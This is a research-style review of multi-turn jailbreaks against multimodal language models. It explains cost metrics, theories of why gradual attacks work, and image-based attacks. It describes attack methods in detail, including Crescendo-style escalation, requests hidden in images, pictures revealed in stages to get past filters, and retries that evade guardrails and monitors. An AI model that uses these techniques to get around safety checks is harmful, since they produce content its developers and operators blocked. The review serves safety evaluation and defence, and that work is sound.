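# Multi-turn jailbreaks of multimodal models and what they cost in interactions

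## What a multi-turn jailbreak is and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a program that generates text. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. The simplest jailbreaks consist of one message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads the request over several exchanges in one conversation, so that no single message contains all of it. Many current models are also multimodal, meaning they accept images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. An attacker can therefore put part of the request outside the text.

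Researchers first studied multi-turn jailbreaks on models that read only text. Several groups described such attacks in 2024, among them Crescendo, which moves a conversation gradually from harmless questions towards a forbidden one. Work with images followed in the autumn of 2025. *LLaVAShield* (2025) introduced a guardrail, a separate model that screens a chat model's inputs or outputs, for multi-turn dialogues with pictures. *SafeMT* (2025) supplied 10,000 test samples built from harmful requests with accompanying images and tested 17 models on them. In January 2026, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) added matched dialogues with and without the picture, so that testers can isolate what the picture contributes. Another paper from that month, *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), noted that open training data for multimodal multi-turn safety was still missing. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues,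 2026), a systematic review whose search closed in August 2026, found 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods, only a few of which involve images or tools.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A chat model keeps nothing in mind between two replies. Each time a user writes, the software around the model passes it the conversation history, which is all the earlier messages and replies, with the new message at the end. The model reads the whole of this again and writes the next reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason: the developer sends the full history with every request, except in a test feature that holds it on the company's servers for a few minutes. OpenAI offers developers several ways to let its servers store the history, but it still charges for every earlier token in the chain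 as fresh input. (A token is the unit in which models read text, often a word or part of one.)

An earlier exchange can therefore influence a later reply only if its text is still in the history. A user who controls that history, as a developer does, can delete an exchange, and the model will then reply as if it had never happened.

In refusal training, which happens while the developer is still adjusting the model, the developer shows the model harmful requests together with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines requests of that kind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, criticises the traditional form of this training for drawing a binary boundary that depends on a judgement about the user's intent. OpenAI's replacement, which it used for GPT-5, scores the output instead. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity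 and gains reward for safe help. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive refusals, summarises recent research as showing that refusal training often stays shallow and depends on surface behaviour. Multi-turn jailbreaks exploit the reliance on intent, which is harder to judge when a request is spread over several turns. Scoring outputs should help in principle, because the harmful material has to appear in some reply, but an attacker can also collect that material in parts.

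### The attacker and the formal definition

Most work on multi-turn jailbreaks assumes a black-box attacker, who has roughly the access of an ordinary customer. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing such attacks under equal conditions, specifies that this attacker has no access to the model's parameters, its internal states, the probabilities it assigns to words, its safety classifiers or the system prompt (the operator's hidden instruction to the model). The attacker can send messages, read the replies and choose the next message accordingly. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that Vassilev presented for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls this "query access", a much weaker capability than control over the training data, the model or the source code.

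The definition itself needs little notation. Let x be the harmful output that the attacker wants, and let Hₜ be the conversation history after turn t. H₀ contains the system prompt if there is one and is otherwise empty. At turn t the attacker sends a message qₜ, and the target model M, the model under attack, answers with a reply that depends on the message and on everything before it:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

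Adding the new pair to the history gives Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. A judge (a person, another model or a fixed rule) assigns a score sₜ for how far the output achieves x. Given a threshold τ and a budget of N turns, the jailbreak succeeds at the first turn t ≤ N for which sₜ ≥ τ, and fails if there is no such turn.

The threshold τ can affect whether a conversation counts as a successful jailbreak and how many turns the jailbreak takes. Suppose a judge scores replies from 1 to 5 and gives the three replies in a conversation scores of 1, 4 and 5. With τ = 4, the jailbreak succeeds at turn 2. With τ = 5, it succeeds at turn 3, so it fails under a two-turn budget.

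The formula does not specify whether sₜ depends on the latest reply alone or on all of Hₜ. Zhang and colleagues point out that this matters because a model may refuse the final request after it has already given away useful pieces of the answer. A judge that reads only the final reply will record a refusal. The attack can work even if the early replies are harmless, as they often are.

Li and colleagues require a multi-turn jailbreak to have at least two attacker messages, each with a real reply from the target model. This excludes single messages that contain an invented dialogue, because the model answers only once. They also distinguish the judge, which is part of the experiment and knows x, from the monitor, which is part of the deployed system and does not. The monitor may see only the current message, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations. A high success rate as scored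 by the judge doesn't show whether a monitor would have stopped the conversation partway through.

### Turns, queries, attempts and steps

The standard result of a jailbreak test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the judge rules that the attack succeeded. A request counts the same whether the attack succeeds on the first try or the fortieth, so ASR doesn't show how much interaction a success took. Attack papers measure that interaction in different units.

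Suppose an attacker builds a three-turn conversation. The first message takes three tries to get a useful reply, and the second and third take four each. The attacker discards each failed try and sends a new version from the same point in the conversation, so the failures never enter the history. The finished transcript shows only three of the eleven replies the target model produced.

| Unit | What it counts | In the example |
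|---|---|---|
| Turn | One attacker message and one reply that remain in the conversation | 3 |
| Target query | Any call to the target model, including discarded retries | 11 |
| Attempt | One full conversation under one attack plan | 1 |
| Environment step | One action by an agent, such as a click, and the observation that follows | 0 |

If the attacker had first tried a different plan and given it up after nine queries, the total would rise to two attempts and twenty target queries. A paper could still correctly describe the result as a jailbreak in three turns.

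Retries also use more input tokens as the conversation gets longer, because the model rereads the history each time. If every message in the example has 100 tokens and every reply 400, a query uses 100 input tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second and 1,100 at the third. Without retries, the conversation would have used 1,800 input tokens. With the eleven queries, it uses 300 + 2,400 + 4,400 = 7,100, more than half of them in the last turn. Providers may charge less for text they have recently processed, but the number of calls stays the same.

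Zhang and colleagues set separate limits on turns, retries, total interactions with the target model and sampled strategies. Their stricter test condition allows three retries per turn and ten interactions in all. The conversation in the example would stay within the retry limit but exceed the interaction limit.

Target queries are the unit that matters most to a defender. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that each further call to the protected model gives the operator another chance to notice the attack and step in. Work on the attacker's own machine gives no such chance. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, add that commercial providers limit the rate of calls and may suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. They also note that an outsider can count calls exactly but can only guess at the computation inside a closed model. They therefore compare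 attacks at the same budget of B target calls and separately report how often each attack calls its own helper model. They count every generated reply as a call, even when one batched request returns several.

A query budget does not determine the number of turns in a conversation. In the protocol of He and colleagues, each call contains only the current message, with no history. An attack that makes twenty calls under this protocol therefore consists of twenty one-message conversations, even if it uses each reply to write the next message. Twenty calls could also make up one long conversation or four conversations of five turns. A success rate "at 20 queries" could describe any of these cases, though they would look quite different to a monitor.

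Attempts should be counted separately because repetition alone raises the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* where p = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but ninety attempts with the same attack produce at least one success about 60% of the time. They warn that the formula does not hold for attacks that learn from failure, or when some requests are harder than others. They also show that the number of replies a judge scores can understate the number the target model produced. One rewriting method in their comparison could generate up to 25 replies per request, but only five went forward to the final selection.

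All of these differences affect cost per success, the obvious summary figure. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of multi-turn attacks, calculates it by dividing the average effort per request by the success rate, measuring effort in whatever unit the attack uses. This works well for comparing two defences against the same attack, since the unit cancels out, but it cannot rank two attacks if the effort is measured in conversations for one and single replies for the other.

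### How an image enters the model

Most of the multimodal models in this literature are vision-language models. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. A connector converts these into the form that the language model uses internally for text. The language model then processes the converted picture together with the words and writes the reply. Das and colleagues place the basic safety training in the language model, so the encoder and connector have already converted a harmful request in a picture by the time it reaches the part with that training.

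Like any message, a picture stays in the conversation history, and the model processes it again at later turns. In Anthropic's example for developers, one picture with a one-line question takes 1,030 input tokens, compared with 12 for a short greeting. A picture sent in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation would add about 10,000 input tokens in total, before any retries.

### Chat tests and agents

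Nearly all the success rates in this field come from static evaluations, which run an attack on a fixed list of harmful requests and score the text of the replies. The model has no environment to act in. An interactive agent, by contrast, pursues a task by taking actions in software or the physical world, such as clicking through a website, running a program or steering a robot, and reading the results.

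*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction in general, draws the line slightly differently. It calls a test static if the conversation is fixed in advance, so the model's reply doesn't affect what it reads next, and interactive if the next input depends on the reply. Environments in which a model plans and uses tools form a further category, with a wider range of possible actions. An adaptive jailbreak is interactive under this scheme because the attacker reacts to each reply. But the attacker reacts only with more text, nothing outside the conversation changes, and the attacker can return to an earlier point and try again as often as the budget allows.

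An attacker may not be able to undo an exchange with an agent, because an action can alter a file or send a message, and deleting the exchange from the history does not reverse it. An exchange may also include several environment steps, each of which takes time and can leave a record. For these reasons, a multi-turn jailbreak that looks strong in a chat test, where retrying takes little effort, may be poorly suited to agents. However, agents routinely work through long histories, so a gradual attack might be harder to detect there, and an attacker who needs only one success may accept the extra time and the risk of leaving records. Whether success in static evaluations predicts a practical threat to interactive agents has to be judged from the evidence on success rates, query counts and agent experiments.

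## How a conversation leads a model away from refusing

A model that refuses a harmful request in one message will sometimes fulfil it at the end of a conversation that approaches the same goal gradually. Several attacks exploit this weakness. Crescendo (2024) builds each new question on the model's own replies. Chain of Attack (2024) treats the conversation as a series of steps, each closer in meaning to the harmful goal, and revises the steps in response to the replies. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses an effect from social psychology in which a person who has agreed to something small becomes more likely to agree to something larger.

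There are three common explanations of why multi-turn jailbreaks work: each message may look harmless on its own, the model may stay consistent with what it has already said, or its internal representation of the exchange may drift towards "harmless" as the conversation goes on. More than one of these can be true at once, but they predict different results when an experimenter removes part of the conversation. The experiments that test them have all used text without images.

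### Length alone does not explain it

A long conversation by itself does little to weaken a model's refusals. Li and colleagues tested this on four models. They sent a harmful request directly, repeated it after each refusal with small changes of wording, or started from safe, related topics and moved gradually towards it, as in Foot-in-the-Door. The direct request succeeded in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the model. Repetition added only two to six percentage points, while the gradual approach succeeded in 44% to 96% of cases.

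Repetition is an imperfect control because a conversation full of refusals differs from a friendly one in more than its direction. So in a second test, on seven models, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and varied the questions before the final request. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild, or came in a jumbled order. Averaged over the models, the final request succeeded 89% of the time after escalating questions, 77% after mild ones and 60% after jumbled ones.

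The effect of escalating questions varies by model, which the averages don't show. On the two Vicuna models, which have weak safety training, mild questions worked exactly as well as escalating ones. On Llama-3, the success rate was 82% after escalating questions and 46% after mild ones. So mild questions are enough for some models, and escalation matters mainly for models that are harder to jailbreak.

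### Messages that look harmless on their own

Zhang and colleagues point out that many safety mechanisms work best when harmful intent is explicit and appears in a single turn. A gradual attack avoids such a turn. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detection, describes Crescendo as an attack in which no single turn looks unsafe, and concludes that a detector has to read the dialogue history.

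This explains well why a filter that checks messages one at a time would miss the attack, but it explains less completely why the target model complies, because that model processes the whole conversation before every reply. Either the model fails to connect the messages, or it connects them and answers anyway. The measurements of its internal state described below give some evidence about which of these happens.

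### Consistency with earlier replies

Freedman and Fraser described the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). In the experiment that Weng and colleagues cite, people who had displayed a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more willing to put up a large one later. The usual explanation is that people want to act consistently with what they have already done. *Foot In The Door* (2024) used this idea of cognitive consistency to explain well-known jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues, in a later paper with almost the same title, applied it to whole conversations. They predicted that a model that had answered a slightly harmful request would be more likely to answer a worse one, and their attack reached an average success rate above 90% on seven models.

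A high success rate is weak evidence for this explanation, though, since the other explanations also predict success. The human effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019) report that later studies have tended to find small effects, and none as large as the original. In their 2003 repeat of the original experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but failed in Poland.

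A chat model can stay consistent with itself only through the text of its earlier replies. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took successful Crescendo conversations and sent the entire history to the model as one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The model generally still produced the harmful answer. The text of the earlier replies may therefore matter, but the model doesn't seem to treat them as commitments it has made. They note that this method is of little practical use to an attacker, who would have to write the model's replies as well as the questions.

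### Drift in the model's internal state

A model converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called the token's representation, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful text from harmless text using only these representations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft used this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on a version hardened with "circuit breakers", a form of training that changes the model's representations of harmful material so that it can no longer complete a harmful answer. They trained their probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. On held-out data of the same kind, the probes were right more than 99% of the time.

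They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final, harmful reply fixed, word for word. They varied k, the number of most recent turns that the model read. At k = 1 the model read only the last message and the reply, and at k = n it read the whole n-turn conversation. For each k, they measured the share of tokens in the final reply that the probe classified as harmful.

The share that the probe classified as harmful tended to fall as k grew. In four of the five conversations, the sharpest drop came between k = 1 and k = 2. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the history with the direct request, the share rose consistently. The probe therefore classified the same words as harmful after a direct request and as mostly harmless after a gradual conversation. The researchers suggest that each message lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's state stays in a "benign"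 region from one turn to the next, and the final answer falls in that region too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations the probe then classified more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the model's own words had helped shift its state. In others the change was much smaller, and they suspect that the attacker's messages caused most of the shift. These results partly support the consistency explanation.

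The drift would explain why defences built on single messages work poorly against multi-turn attacks. In earlier tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64% against the original.

The evidence for the drift itself is thin, coming from five conversations, one attack and one family of models. All five attacks succeeded, so we can't tell from them whether the drift also occurs when an attack fails. The probe was trained on short exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be responding to some other difference between these and a Crescendo conversation.

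Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, changed both the training data and the place of measurement, and their results complicate the picture. They ran Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks against three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They worked with the representation h at the end of the attacker's message, where Bullwinkel and colleagues had looked at the tokens of the reply. For each model they computed a "harmfulness direction", the difference between two averages:

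v = mean(h for harmful conversations) − mean(h for harmless conversations)

Each new conversation is scored by how far its h points along v. Husieva and Alvarez measured how well these scores separate harmful from harmless conversations using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The harmful and harmless goals came in pairs on the same topic so that v would not simply pick up the topic.

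The separation improved as the attacks went on, most clearly for Crescendo. It was best when the model read the full history and generally worse when it read only the latest message. This fits the idea that a gradual attack spreads its harm over many messages. It also suggests that the models connect these messages, at least to the extent that their internal states carry the information.

It is less clear why the models answered anyway. Husieva and Alvarez compared v with a second direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, which they use as a rough stand-in for refusal. The two directions were only weakly aligned. They build on earlier work on single messages, which found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Their results suggest that the same is true of long conversations.

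The two studies can both be right. A probe trained on single messages may classify a gradual attack as harmless because it doesn't resemble the harmful messages in the training data, while a measure built from whole conversations can still detect it. In that case, the "drift towards harmless" is a drift away from what blunt requests look like, and the model may still have the information it would need to refuse. But Husieva and Alvarez didn't intervene on the models, so their results are correlations. They also suggest that the separation may improve simply because later messages in an attack state the harmful intent more openly.

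### Replaying attacks without their early messages

In all three explanations, the early part of the conversation helps the attack, whether by spreading out the harmful intent, building up a record of agreement or moving the model's internal state. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether the target model needs to read that part. They deleted the earliest attacker messages from finished attacks and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote all its replies afresh. If the shortened attack did as well as the original, the deleted messages had not been necessary for the rest to work.

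Suppose the original attack reached a judge's score of sⱼ at turn j, and let s̃ⱼ,ₖ be the score when only the last k of those j messages are sent in a new conversation. The effective horizon is the smallest k that recovers the original score, within a tolerance ε:

H_eff = min { k ∈ {1, …, j} : s̃ⱼ,ₖ ≥ sⱼ − ε }

The effective-horizon ratio, H_eff / j, is the effective horizon divided by the original length. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed all its messages. If no value of k recovers the score, the horizon is undefined.

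In one of their examples, the judge scored the turns of a five-turn attack 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counts as success. The last message scored 4 when sent alone in a new conversation, but the last two messages together scored 5, so the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4.

Wei and colleagues applied the test to two different kinds of attack. In X-Teaming, several cooperating models plan and conduct the conversation. TROJail uses a single attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful conversations. Each attack had its own target model and judge. The main comparison used 200 harmful requests and a limit of five turns.

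Successful two-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if it needed only the last message, and 1 otherwise. If p is the share that needed only the last message, the average is 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − p/2, so p is 54% for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail. Attacks of three or more turns had an average ratio of about 0.5 to 0.6. Few five-turn attacks had succeeded in the main comparison, so Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming again on 1,500 requests, which produced 111 successful five-turn attacks with an average ratio of 0.51.

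They found the same pattern in X-Teaming attacks that failed, measuring the horizon at the turn where each attack scored highest. For attacks that peaked at a score of 4, the average ratio was 0.73 when the peak came at the second turn and 0.53 when it came at the fifth.

Longer attacks depend on more history, even when the ratio stays near one half. The average two-turn X-Teaming attack needed about 1.5 messages, and the average five-turn attack needed about 2.6. Most of the history they depend on is recent. Bullwinkel and colleagues found something similar inside the model, where the largest shift usually came from adding the second-to-last turn.

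These results count against any explanation that needs a long build-up. If an attack worked by collecting small agreements from the start of a conversation, deleting the first half should usually break it. The two-turn results favour the simplest explanation, that the attacker found a wording the model didn't refuse. In more than half of the two-turn attacks, the target model would have answered the final message with no preparation. The consistency effect and the internal drift could still operate over the last two or three turns.

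The measure depends on the judge and the tolerance. It also depends on chance, because the target model writes new replies each time. One lucky replay can shorten a horizon and one unlucky replay can lengthen it, so Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays. They deleted messages only from the beginning. An attack might also survive the loss of a message from the middle, and the horizon would then overstate how much history the attack needs.

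### Finding an attack and repeating it

The replays show which messages the target model had to read once the attacker had found the right ones. Wei and colleagues stress that the replays don't show the attacker could have found those messages without the earlier exchanges. Early replies may have taught the attacker how the model responds to a topic and what to ask next, even if the attack later works without them.

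Many of the turns in a multi-turn jailbreak seem to be spent finding an attack that works. Repeating that attack takes fewer messages, so a monitor that sees only the repeat has less evidence. The number of turns in a published attack is therefore a better measure of how many it takes to find the attack than of how many it takes to reuse it.

Other work has shortened attacks further by rewriting them. M2S, a 2025 method that Wei and colleagues contrast with their own, turns a multi-turn jailbreak into a single new prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that Crescendo conversations can often be condensed into shorter single prompts. An attack therefore doesn't always need several turns to succeed. These results are less useful than the replays for identifying which turns mattered, because a rewritten prompt can include information from the entire dialogue.

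An attacker can also do much of the searching before the conversation starts. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an attacker model that earned more reward in training the earlier it succeeded. Against four target models, its successful attacks took between 1.2 and 1.4 turns on average, and the median success came on the first turn. Most of the later turns in its five-turn conversations came after the attack had already worked. Li and colleagues' definition of a multi-turn jailbreak excludes successes on the first turn. Because the reward was designed to produce early successes, the result doesn't show that attackers without such training could skip the early turns.

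It is not known whether effective horizons are as short outside chat. Wei and colleagues expect the dependence on history to be more complicated for agents, whose later actions may rely on a particular message or observation from much earlier.

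## What images change in a multi-turn jailbreak

The experiments on why gradual attacks work all used text. An image lets the attacker put part of the request outside the text, but it also gives the target model another chance to detect it. Whether the image helps the attacker overall depends partly on what it contributes to the conversation.

### Two roles for a picture

*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built MT-JailBench) sorts image attacks by the role of the picture. In most of these attacks, the picture is a wrapper for a harmful request. The attacker writes the request inside the image, where a filter that checks only typed text will not find it, or adds computed noise that disturbs the model's internal representations. In principle, the request is complete without the picture, and a text-only model could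 recover it.

In the other kind, which they call visual exclusivity, the picture is the basis of the harm. A user might upload a technical drawing of a dangerous device and ask in neutral words how the parts fit together. The typed question is harmless, and the drawing contains no hidden message. The answer becomes harmful only when the model works out from the drawing how the parts relate.

The formal definition uses a picture I, a typed question q and a harmful goal g. A judge J gives a reply 1 if it fulfils g and 0 if it doesn't. M_text is a strong model that reads only text, M_mm is a target model that also reads images, and E stands for the average over many tries. An example counts as visually exclusive if it meets three conditions:

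- Text insufficiency: E[J(M_text(q′))] ≈ 0. The text-only model almost never fulfils the goal from the question alone, even when the tester tries paraphrases q′ of it.
- Visual sufficiency: E[J(M_mm(I, q))] ≫ 0. A model that sees the picture fulfils the goal in a substantial share of tries, possibly over several turns.
- Non-textual irreducibility: E[J(M_text(q′ + D(I)))] ≈ 0. The text-only model still fails when it also receives D(I), a written description of the picture, or the text extracted from it, of up to 512 tokens.

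Zhang and colleagues expect common filters to miss these attacks because of irreducibility. Some filters use optical character recognition to extract written words from an image, but a technical drawing contains at most a few labels, which are harmless by themselves. Other filters ask a model to caption the picture and screen the caption, but a caption loses most of the detail about how the parts connect and where they sit. Noise-removal software doesn't help either, because the picture has no noise to remove.

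This argument has a gap. Irreducibility means that a caption lacks the detail needed to carry out the goal, but a filter only has to recognise a dangerous subject, and a rough caption may be enough for that. When the attack that Zhang and colleagues built failed, the most common reason was that the target model recognised the subject of the picture and refused immediately.

They did find that one guardrail, Llama Guard 3 Vision, missed most of their multi-turn attacks, though it screens both text and images. When they put it in front of an open model, the success rate of direct requests fell from 11.9% to 0.3%, while the multi-turn attack's fell only from 54.4% to 49.4%. But the attack relies on mild wording and several turns as well as the picture, so the test doesn't show which of these got it past the guardrail.

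The formulas also don't distinguish a model that can't answer from one that refuses, since J is 0 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has extensive safety training, as their text-only model. If a picture contains only a written forbidden request and a tester gives the extracted words to Claude, Claude will probably refuse, so the picture passes the irreducibility test even though it is a pure wrapper. Excluding wrappers therefore depended mainly on human inspectors. A text-only model without safety training would have made the formal test more informative.

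VE-Safety, which follows these criteria, contains 440 pairs of questions and real images in 15 categories, including floor plans, circuit diagrams, chemical formulas and medical images. Without the images, none of the 440 questions produced a harmful answer, and adding captions didn't change that. Three annotators independently checked 100 randomly chosen pairs, and all three accepted 96 of them.

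### A request written into the picture

The attack by Das and colleagues puts the harmful request in the image as text, and the typed messages lead up to it over three turns. The first turn is harmless by design, so they scored only the second and third.

One test of five models used 520 requests, 40 from each of the 13 categories in MM-SafetyBench, a widely used set of harmful requests with pictures. The attack's success rate rose from turn 2 to turn 3 on all five models, reaching 91.5% on LLaVA-7B (a small open model), 82.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.3% on GPT-4o.

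The scoring is lenient because an attack counted as successful if either of two judges, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the reply at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. One judge's mistake is therefore enough to count a harmless reply as a success. If each judge wrongly gave 10% of harmless replies a 4 or higher, independently of the other, 19% of harmless replies would count as successful attacks.

Das and colleagues also scored the same replies with Mistral-7B in place of GPT-4. The rate on GPT-4o fell from 77.3% to 67.5%, a difference of 51 replies. If Gemini's ratings stayed the same, at least 51 replies had passed only because of GPT-4's vote. With Mistral-7B, the rate for LLaVA-13B fell from 24.4% at turn 2 to 16.5% at turn 3, while the other four models still showed a clear increase.

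They also rated 65 replies from each of two models by hand. They counted 45 successes on GPT-4o, compared with the original judges' 48, and one more than the judges on LLaVA-7B. The lenient rule therefore inflates the GPT-4o figure somewhat but doesn't account for most of it.

A second concern is that 200 of the 520 test requests come from five of the 13 categories: political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions. A model that answers such a request may do little harm, and many people would not call the answer a jailbreak. Even if the attack succeeded on all 200 of these requests with GPT-4o, it must also have succeeded on at least 202 of the other 320, or 63%. With the second pair of judges, the same calculation gives 47%.

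The comparison with earlier attacks is weaker. Das and colleagues compared their attack with three single-turn attacks on two models, but copied three of the six baseline figures from other papers, whose judges and test samples may have differed. The highest baseline on GPT-4o, 68.6%, is one of the copied figures. The two baselines they ran themselves on GPT-4o reached 12.3% and 19.8%.

Most importantly, the researchers didn't run the same conversation without the picture. The attack combines a written request inside an image with a gradual approach, which might have worked nearly as well with typed text. The results show that a three-turn attack with pictures can succeed often on these models, but not how much the pictures contributed.

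### Pictures that put the model on guard

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a different attack in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*. They ran the text attack Chain of Attack on 60 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, against three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Then they ran it again with generated pictures related to the requests.

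Images lowered the attack's average success rate from 70.6% to 57.2%. Most of the drop came from Llama-3.2-Vision, where the attack succeeded on 19 requests (31.7%), down from 38 (63.3%). It succeeded on four fewer requests on LLaVA and one fewer on Qwen2.5-VL.

Choi and colleagues attribute the result on Llama to its stronger safety mechanism for images. The model can identify the harm in a picture of a bomb or a riot and become more resistant. A gradual attack relies on each message looking harmless on its own, but a picture of the harmful subject makes at least one message look harmful. The picture also stays in the conversation history for every later reply.

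A follow-up test on 30 requests, with only one attempt per attack, suggests that pictures can also make a request less clear. The average success rate was 72.2% with text alone and 62.2% with pictures added to the same text. When the attacker also replaced the harmful words in the text, leaving the picture to convey them, the average fell to 47.8%, and the rate on Llama fell to 20.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this last drop to messages that no longer express the original request clearly. That problem would also affect models with weak image safety, and the rate did fall on all three models.

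Their own attack, MAPA, tries text alone, the same text with a picture, and altered text with a picture at each turn, and keeps the reply closest in meaning to the harmful goal. It can also redo a turn or go back to an earlier one. On the original 60 requests, it averaged 96.7%.

Most of MAPA's advantage over Chain of Attack, a rise from 70.6% to 96.7%, seems to come from its search and retry procedure rather than its flexible use of images. On the 30-request sample, an otherwise unchanged text-only version of MAPA reached 82.2%, compared with 88.9% for the full version. The gap is two requests out of 30 on each of the three models. Some of it may come from extra tries, since the full version collects three replies and the text-only version collects one. Most successful turns on LLaVA and Qwen did use images, but the text-only result shows that the attack could usually have succeeded without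 them.

These samples and models are small, and one image generator made all the pictures. MAPA also succeeded on 88.3% of requests against GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, but Choi and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison of text and pictures on that model.

### Pictures that supply the missing information

In a visual exclusivity attack, the attacker can't drop the picture because the answer depends on it. Zhang and colleagues built MM-Plan for this case, using a small open model to plan the whole conversation before it starts, including any changes to the picture between turns. They trained the planner by reinforcement learning on 80 VE-Safety examples, with a judge's score as the reward, and used 40 more for validation and 320 for testing.

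| Target model | Direct request | Best earlier attack | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.4% | 36.9% |

The judge here was stricter than the one used by Das and colleagues. It counted only replies that gave specific instructions based on the content of the picture, excluding general discussion of the topic. Rates in the 40s on this test can therefore represent a more serious failure than higher rates under a more lenient judge. The best earlier attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was FigStep, a single-turn wrapper that writes the request inside an image, and the best on GPT-5 was Crescendo.

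When Zhang and colleagues stopped the picture from changing during the conversation, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 27.5 points to about 19%, close to Crescendo's 18.1%. They suggest that a picture seen in stages gets past filters that would reject it whole. Spreading a request over several messages works on the same principle.

The headline rate of 46.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines the two roles of an image, however. By default, MM-Plan also renders the final question as text in an image, which is a wrapper technique. Without this step, the rate was 41.3%. Visual exclusivity therefore still accounts for most of the result, but a benchmark built to study it should report the lower figure first.

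Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a target, the judge, and the text-only model that checked the benchmark. A model that judges replies to attacks on itself could be biased in either direction. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this concern. On a sample of 400 conversations, the judge agreed with the consensus of nine human annotators 92.3% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe and 88.5% on whether it was actionable. Three other commercial models agreed with its verdicts at least 97.8% of the time.

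Another possible problem is that 106 of the 320 test examples reuse goals from training, though with different images. The effect was small. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, MM-Plan succeeded on 48.1% of these examples and 45.3% of those with new goals.

The comparison with earlier attacks favours MM-Plan because it was trained against the target model and they were not. A planner trained against Qwen3-VL-8B and then used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, only about five points ahead of FigStep. The multi-turn baselines also had to use an untrained version of the same small planner model, which may have lowered their success rates. MM-Plan is the strongest attack in the test, but much of its lead depends on training against the target.

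An attacker also needs a suitable picture. Someone who already has a technical drawing gains an explanation of it, which may be dangerous, but someone without one gains nothing from this kind of attack.

### The same attack with and without pictures

Whether pictures help an attack that could also work in text depends on the target model and probably on what the picture shows. The best evidence comes from tests that run the same attack with and without pictures. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, ran such tests on larger commercial models with 100 requests. Unlike Choi and colleagues, they used harmless pictures from the internet. They tested Chain of Attack and their own multi-turn attack, iDecep, which hides the purpose of the conversation from the start.

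| Attack | Picture | Target model | Text only | With pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Generated from the request | LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Chain of Attack | Generated from the request | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Chain of Attack | Generated from the request | Llama-3.2-Vision (11B) | 63.3% | 31.7% |
| Chain of Attack | Harmless | GPT-4o | 34% | 36% |
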